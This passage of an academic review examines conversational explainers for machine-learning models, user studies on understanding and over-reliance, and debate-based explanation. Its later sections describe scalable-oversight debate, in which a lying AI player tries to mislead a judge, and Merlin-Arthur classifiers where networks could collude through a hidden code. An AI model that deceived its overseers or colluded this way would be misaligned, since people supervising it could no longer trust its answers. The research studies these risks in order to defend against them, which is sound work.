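They suggest that accuracy was higher in conversations because the context helps the language model work out what the user wants. The results don't establish this, because the questions differed too. GPT-5.1 wrote the long conversations, and for some of them its prompt included the descriptions of the 11 functions, which probably made the questions easier to match to a function. The conversation tests are also small, so a single question can change the result by 2.5 to 4 points.

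SimXAI's percentages can't be compared directly with TalkToModel's, because they count only whether it chose the right function, while TalkToModel's test required the whole program to be right. SimXAI would have got credit for choosing the "what if" function even if it had set the patient's body mass index to 105 when the user meant glucose. When Nguyen and colleagues reran that conversation, SimXAI changed glucose correctly.

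A language model that writes the reply can also introduce errors by misstating a number or adding a claim of its own, whereas a template copies the result into a fixed sentence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured response-to-tool fidelity, the share of replies that correctly report the explanation method's output and add nothing unsupported. SimXAI's replies met this standard in 93.6% of cases for sentiment and 91.5% for heart rate.

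These errors add to the errors in choosing the function. If the two kinds of error are independent, SimXAI would both choose the right function and report its output correctly about 87% of the time for sentiment (0.925 × 0.936) and 88% for heart rate (0.96 × 0.915). Users can't easily tell which replies are wrong. Showing the function's raw output beside the reply would help, and it would take almost no extra work because the software already has that output.

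SimXAI can also answer without calling a function, using only what its language model learned in training. This is reasonable for a question such as "What does probability mean?" but risky for a question about the model being explained, because there is no function output to check the reply against.

### Explaining language models

Tabular data suits dialogue because a user can name a column and give it a new value. Text has no columns, so a conversational explainer for it needs other operations. *INTERROLANG* (Feldhus, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adapted TalkToModel to three language tasks: answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, detecting offensive posts, and classifying what a speaker is doing in a conversation, such as asking or promising. InterroLang can list the words with the highest Integrated Gradients scores, rewrite a text to change the prediction, or find similar texts in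 the data.

Feldhus and colleagues' best parser was a small language model that first identifies the type of request and then fills in details such as the number of examples. On questions people typed during a user study, it was right 79.3% of the time for the yes-or-no task, 84.3% for offensive posts and 83.9% for conversations. They still consider the problem far from solved.

InterroLang also offers rationales, which are explanations in plain sentences. If a user asks why the classifier labelled a post offensive, the rationale might be that the post contains several insults about someone's body. A different language model writes the rationale after being prompted with examples of plausible ones. It therefore gives a reason why someone might call the post offensive, but the classifier may have used a different reason.

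A language model's rationale for a prediction can differ greatly from a feature attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier recognised messages about atheism by words such as "Posting". A language model asked to justify one of the classifier's labels would probably cite what the message said about God, which would sound much more plausible but misdescribe how the classifier worked. InterroLang presents rationales and attributions in the same chat window, so a user could easily take them for the same kind of evidence.

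### A correct report of a misleading result

Response-to-tool fidelity covers only whether a reply matches the tool's output, and that output can itself fail to match the model. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a reply can be faithful to an output that is incomplete or misleading. Lakkaraju and colleagues warn that current methods are unstable, since a slight change to the input can change the explanation a lot, and that this instability will probably carry over into dialogue.

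For the model a + 2bc at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0, all three Shapley values are 1, although removing b lowers the output by 2 and removing a lowers it by only 1. If a user asks which features matter most, a conversational explainer can accurately report that all three contributed equally, and the user won't learn of this difference. A better language model wouldn't help, because the reply already reports the attribution tool's output correctly.

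Most of the interviewees wanted the system to state how accurate an explanation is. In a sample conversation written by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the system says it is highly confident because its explanations have high fidelity. That would reassure the user but tell her little, since fidelity scores are tests of different claims and can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. It would be more useful to state the specific claim, for example that the attribution scores predict the effect of removing any one feature to within 0.1. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) proposes a verification method and a benchmark aimed at fidelity to the model.

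"What if" questions largely avoid the problem, because the software answers them without an attribution method. It changes the input, runs the model and reports the new output. The answer is exact, but the changed input may be a case that the model was never trained to handle, such as a patient with a glucose level of 50 and a body mass index of 105.

### Finding an interaction by asking

A user can discover that b and c interact in the model a + 2bc by asking what happens when they change. When all three inputs are 1, the output is 3. She asks, "What if c were 0?" and gets 1. She then asks, "And if b were 0 too?" and still gets 1. If the model were a + b + c, which has the same Shapley values, the answers would be 2 and then 1.

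These two answers don't quite settle the matter, because a model that ignores b, such as a + 2c, would give them too. The attribution of 1 to b already rules that out, since a feature that the model ignores gets a Shapley value of 0. Without the attribution, she needs a third question, which is what happens if only b is 0:

| Change | a + 2bc | a + b + c | a + 2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 |
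| c = 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b = 0 and c = 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = 0 only | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Setting b to 0 lowers the output of a + 2bc by 2 if c is still 1, but doesn't change it if c is 0. So b affects the output only when c is present, which the attribution alone could not show.

The conversation works only if the system keeps c at 0 when the user asks about b. Suppose the model is a + b + c and the system mistakenly sets c back to 1 for the second question. The user gets 2 as the answer to both questions and concludes that b has no effect once c is 0, an interaction that doesn't exist in the model. Each reply should state the values of all the features that differ from the original case, as TalkToModel's template did when the system misread the question about glucose.

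Even with a perfect system, the user has to ask the right questions. With n on-off features there are 2^n combinations, or 256 for the eight features in the diabetes data. A user who has just heard that a, b and c contributed equally has no particular reason to change b and c together. TalkToModel has an operation for checking whether features interact, but she would have to suspect an interaction before she thought to ask about it.

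### Should the system volunteer information?

A computer can search for interactions much faster than a user can. To check every pair of features around the current case, it must run the model once on the original case, once for each feature and once for each pair, which makes 37 runs for eight features and 211 for 20. It could then tell the user about the largest interaction without waiting for a question.

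TalkToModel sometimes ends a reply by offering more detail, and it has a button that inserts a random question from a chosen category. InterroLang suggests questions that users can edit. These features help people who don't know what they can ask, but they don't direct users to the question that would correct a particular mistake.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' sample conversation comes closer. A user is surprised that living in a city counts so much towards a prediction of lung cancer, so the system changes that feature and reports that the prediction flips for 4 of 15 people. The user's surprise is a good reason to run an extra test, but three equal scores for a + 2bc look unremarkable, so nothing would prompt the test. *Explanation Navigator* examines more generally whether answering users' questions is enough to correct misunderstandings, and its subtitle proposes "conversational guidance"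 as the remedy.

There are reasons to mention only some interactions. Eight features have 28 pairs, and a reply that mentioned them all would be as hard to use as a long table of interaction scores. Miller found that people expect a selection of causes. But if the system makes the selection, the user loses some of the control that Sokol and Flach want to give them. Some combinations of feature values are also impossible, such as never having borrowed money but having missed two loan payments, and an interaction that appears only in such cases isn't worth mentioning.

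One reasonable rule would be for the system to add information when the attribution it just gave would lead the user to a wrong prediction. After reporting scores of 1, 1 and 1 for a + 2bc, it could remove each feature in turn, which takes only three more runs. The output falls by 1 without a, but by 2 without b and by 2 without c. The system could then remove b and c together to confirm that each has an effect only when the other is present, and tell the user that each therefore matters more than its score suggests.

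Removing one feature at a time can miss interactions between features. Suppose a model outputs 0, 2, 2 or 3 when none, one, two or all three of its features are on. Each feature's Shapley value is 1, and removing any one feature from the full set lowers the output by 1, so the scores look right. But removing a second feature has no further effect. For the diabetes model, the 37-run check of pairs would be safer, and each run takes very little time.

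Answering questions can also expose a lender's model. Sokol and Flach point out that an answer such as "had you been older than 25" reveals an exact threshold, and that someone who asked enough questions could reconstruct the whole decision tree. One protection they suggest is to limit how many questions an untrusted user can ask. Such a limit would also make it harder for an honest applicant to discover that two features interact, so a lender that imposes one has a stronger obligation to volunteer the interactions that affect the applicant's case.

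## Do people understand more when they can ask questions?

A user can discover that two features interact by asking a conversational explainer the right questions. Researchers testing such tools on people have mostly measured something simpler. In some studies, participants looked up facts about a model while using the tool. In others, they had to predict or judge a model after losing access to the tool, which is a better test of understanding.

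### Changing an input and watching the output

Some earlier experiments tested interactive tools without chat. In a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues, people could change a model's inputs and watch its prediction change. They then answered questions such as how a different value of one attribute would affect the prediction. *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) cites the study as evidence that this kind of interaction improves understanding. It also cites a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues in which such interaction led people to find AI models more useful.

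Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, object that Cheng's group didn't measure how much participants could already guess about the model, so their understanding may not have come from the explanations. This is a fair objection to any claim about how much people learned in total. It is a weaker objection to a comparison between interfaces if participants were assigned to them at random, because the groups should then have been about equally good at guessing. Liu's result is weaker evidence because it concerns how useful people thought a model was, not how well they understood it.

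### Finding answers while the tool is open

Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard with similar functions. They recruited 45 health workers, nearly all with little or no experience of machine learning, and 13 machine-learning professionals. Everyone used both tools on the diabetes model, in random order, and answered five multiple-choice questions with each. One sample question was whether glucose mattered more than age in the prediction for a certain patient. Participants could also reply that they couldn't determine the answer.

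| Participants and tool | Questions answered | Correct, of those answered | Correct, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Professionals, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |
| Professionals, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100% | 94% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. People also worked faster with TalkToModel, taking a median of 76 seconds per question, compared with 159 with the dashboard.

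The professionals all had at least graduate-level training in machine learning, but they did no better with the dashboard than the health workers. The difficulty was therefore probably in finding the information. Nearly half of all mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the top features for a single patient. To answer them, dashboard users had to open the right tab, switch to explanations of single cases, select the patient and rank the features, while TalkToModel users typed a sentence.

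That is an advantage for a nurse with a queue of patients. But copying "glucose" from a reply doesn't show that a participant could predict the model's output for anyone else. The professionals may have felt this too. Only 7 of the 13 said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel than the dashboard in future, compared with 73% of the health workers. One professional wrote that they would almost always rather look at the data.

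The user study of SimXAI by Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well people find answers. Thirty laypeople used two chatbots on the diabetes data, the original TalkToModel and a version that replaced the parser and templates with SimXAI's language model. Both used the same explanation methods. Participants answered 92.1% of questions correctly with SimXAI and 59.0% with the original. These figures exclude questions that participants marked as impossible to answer. Counting those as wrong gives 84.1% and 53.3%. Conversations with SimXAI were also shorter, averaging 10.0 turns compared with 12.4, and 24 of the 30 participants preferred it.

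The study shows that a chatbot that interprets questions better gives people more correct answers. It can't show that a conversation is better than a chart, because both groups of answers came from conversations. The questions were also simple, covering facts about the data, a patient's values, the prediction, the most and least important features, and what the model would predict if one feature changed.

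Using TalkToModel with the same diabetes data, health workers in the first study got 91.8% of the questions they answered right, while laypeople in the second got 59.0%. The studies differed in both their participants and their questions. Nguyen's team deliberately included some questions that needed several turns, such as asking for one value and then "How about" another, and TalkToModel had trouble with such follow-ups. Both percentages therefore depend heavily on which questions the researchers chose.

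### Taking the explanations away

Mindlin's team found in a preliminary study that the diabetes data is hard to learn from. They asked 80 computer science students to predict a diabetes model's outputs after seeing explanations. The students had trouble with the medical terms and struggled to remember numerical thresholds and apply them to new patients. So people may be able to look up facts about this model without retaining much.

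For their main experiment, Mindlin and colleagues switched to a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000. Participants went through three phases:

1. They predicted the model's output for several people, with no help.
2. They learned about the model. For each of a series of people, they made a prediction, saw the model's answer with explanations, and then predicted its answer for an edited version of the same person.
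3. They predicted the model's output for the people from the first phase again, without explanations.

In the second phase, one group got a written report with every explanation. The other group clicked on preset questions and read the answers in a chat window. Both groups had access to the same content, including the most important attributes, the edits that would change the prediction, and the effect of changing one attribute alone. Because participants couldn't type their own questions, the comparison tested the effect of choosing what to read next more than the effect of conversation.

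The two groups did about equally well in the first phase, but the interactive group did better in the last phase (p = 0.004). The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the interactive group would beat one from the other group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. The reported p-value fits a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.008, which is still fairly strong evidence. The groups did not differ significantly in their predictions during the learning phase, how well they felt they understood the model, or their confidence.

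The exclusions cast some doubt on this result. The team recruited 200 people and analysed data from 107, leaving out those who didn't finish, worked too fast or failed attention checks. They also left out people who justified their final answers by "Work Life Balance", a random attribute that had no effect on the model. This removes careless participants, but it also removes people who misunderstood the model, and the experiment was supposed to measure understanding. If one format produced more of these misunderstandings than the other, the exclusions distorted the comparison.

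It is also unclear why clicking helped. Choosing a question may make people think about what they don't know. But the report showed everything at once, so some readers may have skimmed it, and a report that revealed one explanation at a time might have worked just as well. Within the interactive group, the 15 people who improved most asked more questions about the effect of changing a single attribute than the 15 who improved least. They also tended to ask first which attributes mattered most. These differences may arise because more motivated people both ask more and learn more. Both sets rated the single-attribute changes the least useful explanation, so a designer who followed their ratings might have removed the part that helped.

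### A fixed page of answers

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) used a stronger static explanation for comparison in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*. They had 42 people predict hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model that shows a plot of each feature's contribution. The researchers deliberately weakened the model by training it on little data, so some of its plots showed implausible patterns, such as higher demand in strong wind.

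Participants first practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly. They saw the model's prediction and its plots, made their own prediction, and then received feedback on both. During practice, one group could consult a chatbot that had access to the model, and the other a fixed page of questions and answers about reading the plots. Everyone then took a test on new cases without the chatbot or the page. They also answered multiple-choice questions about how the model behaved and where it went wrong.

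| Measure | Chatbot | Fixed page | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error in rentals (low is good) | 100.73 | 97.87 | 120.56 for the model |
| Questions about the model's behaviour | 50% | 47% | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about the model's errors | 34% | 31% | 17% by guessing |

Across all participants, the mean error was 99.31, significantly lower than the model's. But the study had no group without assistance, so this difference can't be attributed to the chatbot or the page. Everyone had the plots and the feedback, and most people already know that few want to cycle in very strong wind. Participants also made only modest use of the assistance, though they spent an average of 74 minutes on the study.

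None of the differences between the chatbot and the page was statistically significant, but with 42 participants, the study could have missed a substantial difference in either direction. Its test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference in mean error that runs from about 10 rentals in the chatbot's favour to about 15 in the page's favour, while the participants' whole improvement over the model was 21 rentals. Kruschel and colleagues are therefore too confident in not expecting a much larger sample to change the result, which they base on the small differences they observed. The published results are preliminary, and the team plans a full study that will include a group without assistance and a model that doesn't show its workings.

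The fixed page was probably harder to improve on than Mindlin's report, because Kruschel's team wrote it to answer the questions people had commonly asked in earlier tests. A chatbot has less to add if the designers already know what users will ask.

### Follow-up questions to an expert

Users don't always ask what designers expect, as Zhang and colleagues found when they let people question an expert. Their 120 participants were students and staff at a university who had not been involved in research on explaining AI. Participants saw five images that three networks classified identically, with a saliency map for each network from either LIME or Grad-CAM, and had to choose the network that would be most accurate on new images. The networks' actual accuracies were 84.1%, 71.6% and 56.5%.

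Half the participants then typed questions about another example to what they believed was an AI system, although a human expert wrote the replies. The rest reread the same page for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation. Everyone then repeated the original test. The table gives the share of correct choices, and average ratings of understanding and trust on a seven-point scale, before and after:

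| Method and group | Correct choices | Felt understanding | Trust in the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 38% → 53% | 4.03 → 5.30 | 4.15 → 4.92 |
| LIME, rereading | 37% → 40% | 4.57 → 4.60 | 4.37 → 4.36 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 82% → 92% | 4.17 → 5.43 | 4.40 → 5.19 |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 81% → 79% | 4.07 → 4.40 | 4.22 → 4.42 |

For both methods, the conversation raised the share of correct choices by 12 percentage points more than rereading did. With LIME, people still chose the right network only just over half the time, compared with a third of the time by guessing. People's ratings of their own understanding were again a poor guide to their performance. Before the conversations, people with Grad-CAM maps chose correctly about twice as often as people with LIME maps, but didn't rate their understanding much higher.

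The questions people asked help explain the gain. Of the 397 questions Zhang's team collected, 180 were about basic concepts in machine learning or explanation methods. Several participants thought that a heat map showed the temperature of the animal in the picture, and one asked how the network could measure heat from a photograph. Others thought LIME was the classifier. An expert writing a static page would be unlikely to anticipate the mistake about heat maps, so this is good evidence for letting people ask, although one sentence on the page would correct the mistake once it was known.

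The experiment doesn't show whether conversation or extra information helped, because the group that reread the page had neither. The expert's knowledge may have mattered more than the chance to ask questions, and a written tutorial might have helped as much. A human expert may also be better than dialogue software at spotting confusion.

The choice of images also made the task easier. Zhang's team picked images for which the better networks had more reasonable maps, which covered several distinctive parts of the animal and left out the background. Participants could therefore succeed by learning that a sensible map means a good network. That rule fails when a map looks sensible whatever the network has learned, as guided backpropagation's outlines often do. The choice was legitimate because the researchers wanted to test whether people could use informative maps, but it makes it hard to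 count the increase in trust as a benefit. They did not examine whether the trust was misplaced. An expert who told participants how often saliency methods fail tests with known answers might have lowered their trust.

### Over-reliance on a loan adviser

He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested whether conversation helps people decide when to follow an AI's advice. Their 306 participants each judged ten loan applications with 11 features. For each one, they first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their answer. Chance determined which of five versions a participant used:

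- The control group saw only the recommendation.
- The dashboard group could also open five kinds of explanation, including SHAP values, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and a form for trying out other applicant details.
- A scripted chatbot offered the same explanations through buttons and menus.
- A second scripted chatbot also prompted people to check the three features they had relied on in their first decision.
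- A chatbot based on GPT-4 answered typed questions by running the same explanation methods and describing the results.

The table gives the group averages:

| Measure | Control | Dashboard | Scripted chat | Scripted chat with prompts | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent | 22 | 34 | 52 | 45 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
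| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and theirs was wrong | 35% | 50% | 60% | 52% | 48% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |

The last row shows over-reliance, which means following the model's advice when it is wrong. People in the control group gave up a correct answer 43% of the time. This rose to 71% with the dashboard and 89% with the GPT-4 chatbot. Every kind of explanation significantly increased over-reliance compared with the recommendation alone. Over-reliance was also significantly higher with the GPT-4 chatbot than with the dashboard, but there was no significant difference between the GPT-4 chatbot and the scripted chatbots.

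Explanations did make people more willing to accept good advice, but only the scripted chatbot without prompts was significantly better than the control in this respect. The two effects largely cancelled out, and the groups' accuracy did not differ significantly. The AI was right 70% of the time on these ten applications, so someone who always copied its answer would have done better than the average member of any group. The explanations didn't help people see which recommendations to reject.

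The figures for over-reliance are less precise than they look because, if the AI was wrong on three of the ten applications, each person had at most three chances to keep a correct answer when the AI disagreed. The researchers also added the GPT-4 group as a follow-up, outside the plan they registered before collecting data. The increase from the control group to the dashboard group is the more secure finding because it is large and the comparison was in the original plan.

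He and colleagues found no significant difference in ratings of understanding between the dashboard and the scripted chatbots. One of their three measures of trust was how understandable and predictable people found the AI. People with the dashboard or a scripted chatbot rated it higher on this measure than the control group did, but the chatbots had no significant advantage over the dashboard. The tests therefore don't support the claim in the abstract that the conversational interface can lead to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard. The averages leaned slightly towards the chatbots, and He and colleagues describe the improvements as slight in their conclusion.

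The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three explanation groups on the study's objective measure of understanding. The researchers compared the three features that a participant named as most important to her decision with the SHAP ranking. This measures agreement with SHAP more than understanding. A participant might know that the AI relied on an applicant's income but name other features because she thought it was wrong to do so. And a participant who learned from the chatbot that the model used two features jointly would get no credit for knowing this.

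### The illusion of explanatory depth

He's team think the over-reliance may come from the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to believe they understand how something works in more detail than they do. Most people feel they know how a door lock works until they try to draw the mechanism. A fluent explanation of an AI's decision could create the same false sense of understanding, because following the explanation is much easier than predicting what the AI will do next. People who wrongly believe they understand the AI's reasoning would then see less need to check its answers.

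Researchers could measure the illusion by asking people to rate their understanding of a model before and after explaining it in detail or predicting its outputs. A drop in the rating would show that the first was too high. He and colleagues instead inferred the illusion from the over-reliance and from a correlation, since people who gave higher ratings for understanding, trust and the usefulness of the explanations tended to over-rely more. The correlation is consistent with the illusion, but also with the simpler possibility that some people are generally more trusting, and so give high ratings and accept bad advice.

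The GPT-4 group also fits the theory badly. If better conversation strengthens the illusion and the illusion raises trust, this group should have trusted the AI most. Its trust ratings were slightly lower than those of the other explanation groups, though not significantly, yet it over-relied on the AI the most. Fatigue might explain this, because people in this group spent about an hour on the study and may have stopped challenging the AI's answers. Alternatively, an explanation of why the AI chose an answer may work as an argument for that answer. A chatbot that writes well makes the argument more persuasive, and none of the chatbots was meant to argue the opposite case.

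People can also understand a model better without feeling that they do. Mindlin's interactive group predicted the model's outputs better than the group given the report, but didn't feel that they understood the model better. Dialogue evidently doesn't have to inflate people's confidence, at least when it consists of short, fixed answers and regular tests.

### Does dialogue repair what attributions leave out?

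To test whether dialogue helps people discover interactions, a study would have to ask about joint effects, give the comparison group the same information, and remove the tool before the test, so that people can't just look up the answer. The six studies of dialogue compare as follows:

| Study | Dialogue compared with | Same information for both groups? | Test after the tool was gone? | Any question that required knowing an interaction? |
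|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack and colleagues | Dashboard | Yes, for the questions asked | No | Not among the sample questions |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Report of all the explanations | Yes | Yes | Possibly, but not scored separately |
| Zhang and colleagues | Rereading the same page | No, the expert could add anything | Yes | No |
| He and colleagues | Dashboard, or no explanation | Yes for the scripted chats; GPT-4 could add its own text | No | No |
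| Kruschel and colleagues | Fixed page of questions and answers | Mostly, but only the chatbot could query the model | Yes | No, they were about single features |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Another chatbot | Yes | No | No |

None of these studies shows whether dialogue makes up for the interactions missing from an attribution. Mindlin's comes closest, because its income model was a random forest, which can combine features in complicated ways, so some of the final predictions may have depended on an interaction. But the researchers reported only one overall score, and the interactive group's advantage could have come entirely from cases where a single attribute decided the answer. Their what-if explanations also changed only one attribute at a time, though the suggested edits could change several.

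Some of the tools let people look for interactions. TalkToModel has an operation for this, and participants in He's study could edit several details of an applicant at once. Session records could show how often people changed two features together, which would at least indicate whether they look for joint effects without being prompted.

A direct test wouldn't be difficult to design. Suppose participants learn about the model a + 2bc, where all three features are 1, the output is 3 and each Shapley value is 1. Once they can no longer use the tool, the researcher asks them for the output without c. Someone who only remembers the scores will subtract 1 from 3 and answer 2, while someone who has learned that b and c work together will correctly answer 1. Asking for the output without both b and c wouldn't distinguish them, because both would answer 1.

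The experiment would also need a group that sees the attribution with the interaction written underneath. Without that group, better answers from the people who had a conversation might only mean that they had learned about the interaction, which one more line on the chart could have shown them.

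## Can a debate between two programs explain a classifier?

In the loan study by He and colleagues, the chatbots explained the AI's recommendation without arguing against it, which may be one reason people followed bad advice. A debate adds a second program that argues for a different answer, so that a judge can compare the two arguments. Researchers have used debates to find the right answer to a question and to explain an answer a classifier has already given, but a debate format that works for the first task may not work for the second.

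### A debate about pixels

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Irving and his colleagues hope that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A debate can be short because the players follow one line of argument instead of covering every point and counterpoint. This would help in explaining models, since a full list of feature interactions is usually far too long to read.

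They tried the idea on images of handwritten digits. Two players see the image, but the judge, a neural network, does not. One player argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels from the digit's strokes until the judge has seen four or six. They can't misreport a pixel, so the liar can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to show. Irving and colleagues trained the judge beforehand on randomly chosen pixels and then left it unchanged. The table compares its accuracy on random pixels with how often the honest player won:

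| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to change its claim | Honest wins, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit helped so much because the honest player then had only that digit to rule out. If the liar claims that a 4 is a 9, the honest player only needs pixels that distinguish a 4 from a 9. Without a commitment, the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong digit, so the honest player has to rule out all nine wrong digits. The test with a commitment was still demanding, because Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each wrong digit and counted the image as a win for the liar if the liar won any of the nine games.

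The liar won most often by claiming that a 5 was an 8 or that a 4 was a 9. The honest player could have refuted the first lie by showing that the background is empty where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rules allowed players to show only pixels from the strokes. The rules about what counts as evidence therefore affect which true answers a player can prove.

This game identifies the digit, but it doesn't explain a classifier. The players choose pixels that influence the judge, and another network classifying the same image may rely on different ones. The experiment didn't involve people, but Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people debate whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie, though they played only informally. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar arrangement with language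 models, which describe an image to a judge that can't see it.

### Turning a classifier's answer into a debate

*Explaining Image Classification with Visual Debates* (2022) applies debate to a classifier's own prediction, with players that learn to pick up on reasons their opponents missed. Kori, Glocker and Toni published a version of Visual Debates in 2024. Kori, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, adapted its method as follows:

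1. The first part of the classifier turns an image into a set of numerical features. The software learns a codebook for each class, which is a list of typical features, and replaces each feature of the image with the nearest entry in the predicted class's codebook.
2. A surrogate model learns to reproduce the classifier's answers from these entries.
3. Each class has an agent, which is a small neural network. The agent for the predicted class becomes the proponent, and the agent for the runner-up becomes the opponent.
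4. The agents take turns putting forward one entry from their own codebooks. Training rewards the proponent for high confidence in the predicted class and the opponent for low confidence in it.
5. The agent that receives an argument adds it to the features it already has and recalculates its confidence in the predicted class. If its confidence falls, the argument counts as an attack on the prediction. Otherwise it counts as support.
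6. The debate ends when the agents agree or when new arguments are too similar to earlier ones.

The exchanges are "free" because the agents can interpret the same argument in opposite ways. Kori and colleagues give the example of two agents discussing a pizzeria, one of whom treats pineapple on the pizza as a reason to eat there and the other as a reason not to. For an image classifier, the reader sees a copy of the image for each argument, with the relevant region highlighted.

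### One order instead of all orders

The strength of an argument z, for the agent that receives it, is

strength(z) = | q(E ∪ {z}) − q(E) |

where E is the set of features the agent already has and q is its confidence in the predicted class. This is the size of the change that z makes given what came before. A Shapley value averages such changes, with their signs, over all orders, while a debate gives them for only one order.

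The model a + 2bc at (1, 1, 1) with baseline 0 shows what the reader gains. If an agent has no features at first and receives all three in turn, the strengths are:

| Order of arguments | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, then b, then c | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| c, then b, then a | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Shapley values, for comparison | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first order, adding b has no effect and then adding c has a large one. The Shapley values don't show this difference. But the model a + 2c, which ignores b, would also give 1, 0 and 2 in this order. To learn that the effect of c depends on b, the reader would also have to see c added before b, and a single debate shows only one order. The agents also choose their arguments to win, so they have no particular reason to choose an order that reveals an interaction.

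In Kori and colleagues' debates, every argument attacks or supports the prediction directly, so an agent can't argue that one feature matters only because another is present. Kori and colleagues suggest that future versions could build hierarchies of concepts to allow more interesting relations between arguments.

### Do the debates describe the classifier?

Kori and colleagues tested the method on photographs of animal and human faces and report that the debates were more faithful to the classifiers than attributions were. They used three versions of each of two network designs, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121: a fair version trained on correct labels, a biased version trained after 10% of the labels were randomly switched, and an untrained version.

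One of their two fidelity measures, completeness, is the share of images for which the surrogate reproduces the classifier's answer from the features in the debate. This is unrelated to the completeness of Integrated Gradients, which concerns the sum of the attributions. The other measure, correctness, is how often the surrogate gives the true label when it gets the codebook entries for the whole image. The results for DenseNet were:

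| Images and version | Classifier's accuracy | Correctness of the surrogate | Completeness of the debates | Completeness of the attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces, fair | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Human faces, biased | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.34–0.48 |
| Human faces, untrained | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.36–0.41 |
| Animal faces, fair | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.54–0.70 |
| Animal faces, biased | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.35–0.47 |
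| Animal faces, untrained | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.31–0.36 |

The last column covers Grad-CAM, LIME, a version of SHAP and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's internal activations with those for a baseline.

Correctness compares the surrogate with the true labels instead of with the classifier, so it doesn't measure fidelity. A faithful surrogate should reproduce the classifier's mistakes, so a high correctness score can be a sign of low fidelity when the classifier is often wrong. For the biased classifier of human faces, the surrogate was right 91% of the time and the classifier 61%. If both figures use the same test labels, the two must have disagreed on at least 30% of the images. The same calculation gives at least 18% for the fair classifier of animal faces.

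Completeness does compare the surrogate with the classifier, and the debates did far better on it than the attributions did. But the debates had an advantage, because Kori and colleagues trained the surrogate and the agents together, partly to reproduce the classifier's answers. Grad-CAM involves no training, and LIME only fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of a single image.

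The results on the biased human faces give a further reason for doubt. The surrogate disagreed with the classifier at least 30% of the time when it was given the codebook entries for the whole image, but almost never when it was given the features from the debate. One possible explanation is that the agents' choice of features reveals the classifier's answer, even if the features themselves are poor evidence. The agents begin with that answer because the software assigns their roles from the classifier's two highest-ranked classes. The published scores don't confirm this explanation or rule it out.

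Kori and colleagues also measured how often the two agents ended up agreeing. The agents agreed more often about the biased classifier than about the fair one, for both kinds of images and both network designs. For ResNet on human faces, agreement rose from 31% to 90%. The researchers expected this because switched labels mix the features of different classes. An engineer might therefore be able to use frequent agreement as a sign of bad labels. The researchers also concluded that agents agree less about untrained networks, but in two of the four comparisons, the agents agreed more often about the untrained network than about the fair one.

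Kori and colleagues didn't test the debates on people. A debate might reduce over-reliance by giving users a reason to doubt the prediction, but it might also confuse them, especially because the codebook entries have no names. The researchers plan to work with specialists to give the entries meanings.

OCEAN, by Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025), makes the exchange part of the classifier. Its agents cooperate, choosing visual symbols step by step until they agree on a classification. This approach needs no surrogate of another classifier, but it means replacing the existing classifier instead of explaining it.

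### A helper and a misleader

Merlin-Arthur classifiers also build the explanation into the classifier, and they address the problem of players that reveal the answer through their choice of features. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes three networks named after figures from the legend of King Arthur. Merlin selects part of the input to help Arthur, the classifier, give the right answer, while Morgana selects part of it to make Arthur give a wrong one. Arthur receives one selection at a time, without being told which network made it, and may answer "Don't know".

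Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could develop a code. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands both contain sea and sky. If Merlin always shows a patch of sea for a boat and a patch of sky for an island, Arthur gets every picture right, although neither patch distinguishes a boat from an island. Morgana can fool Arthur by showing him the sky in a boat picture. Arthur then has to answer "Don't know" to both patches, so Merlin has to show the boat or the island instead.

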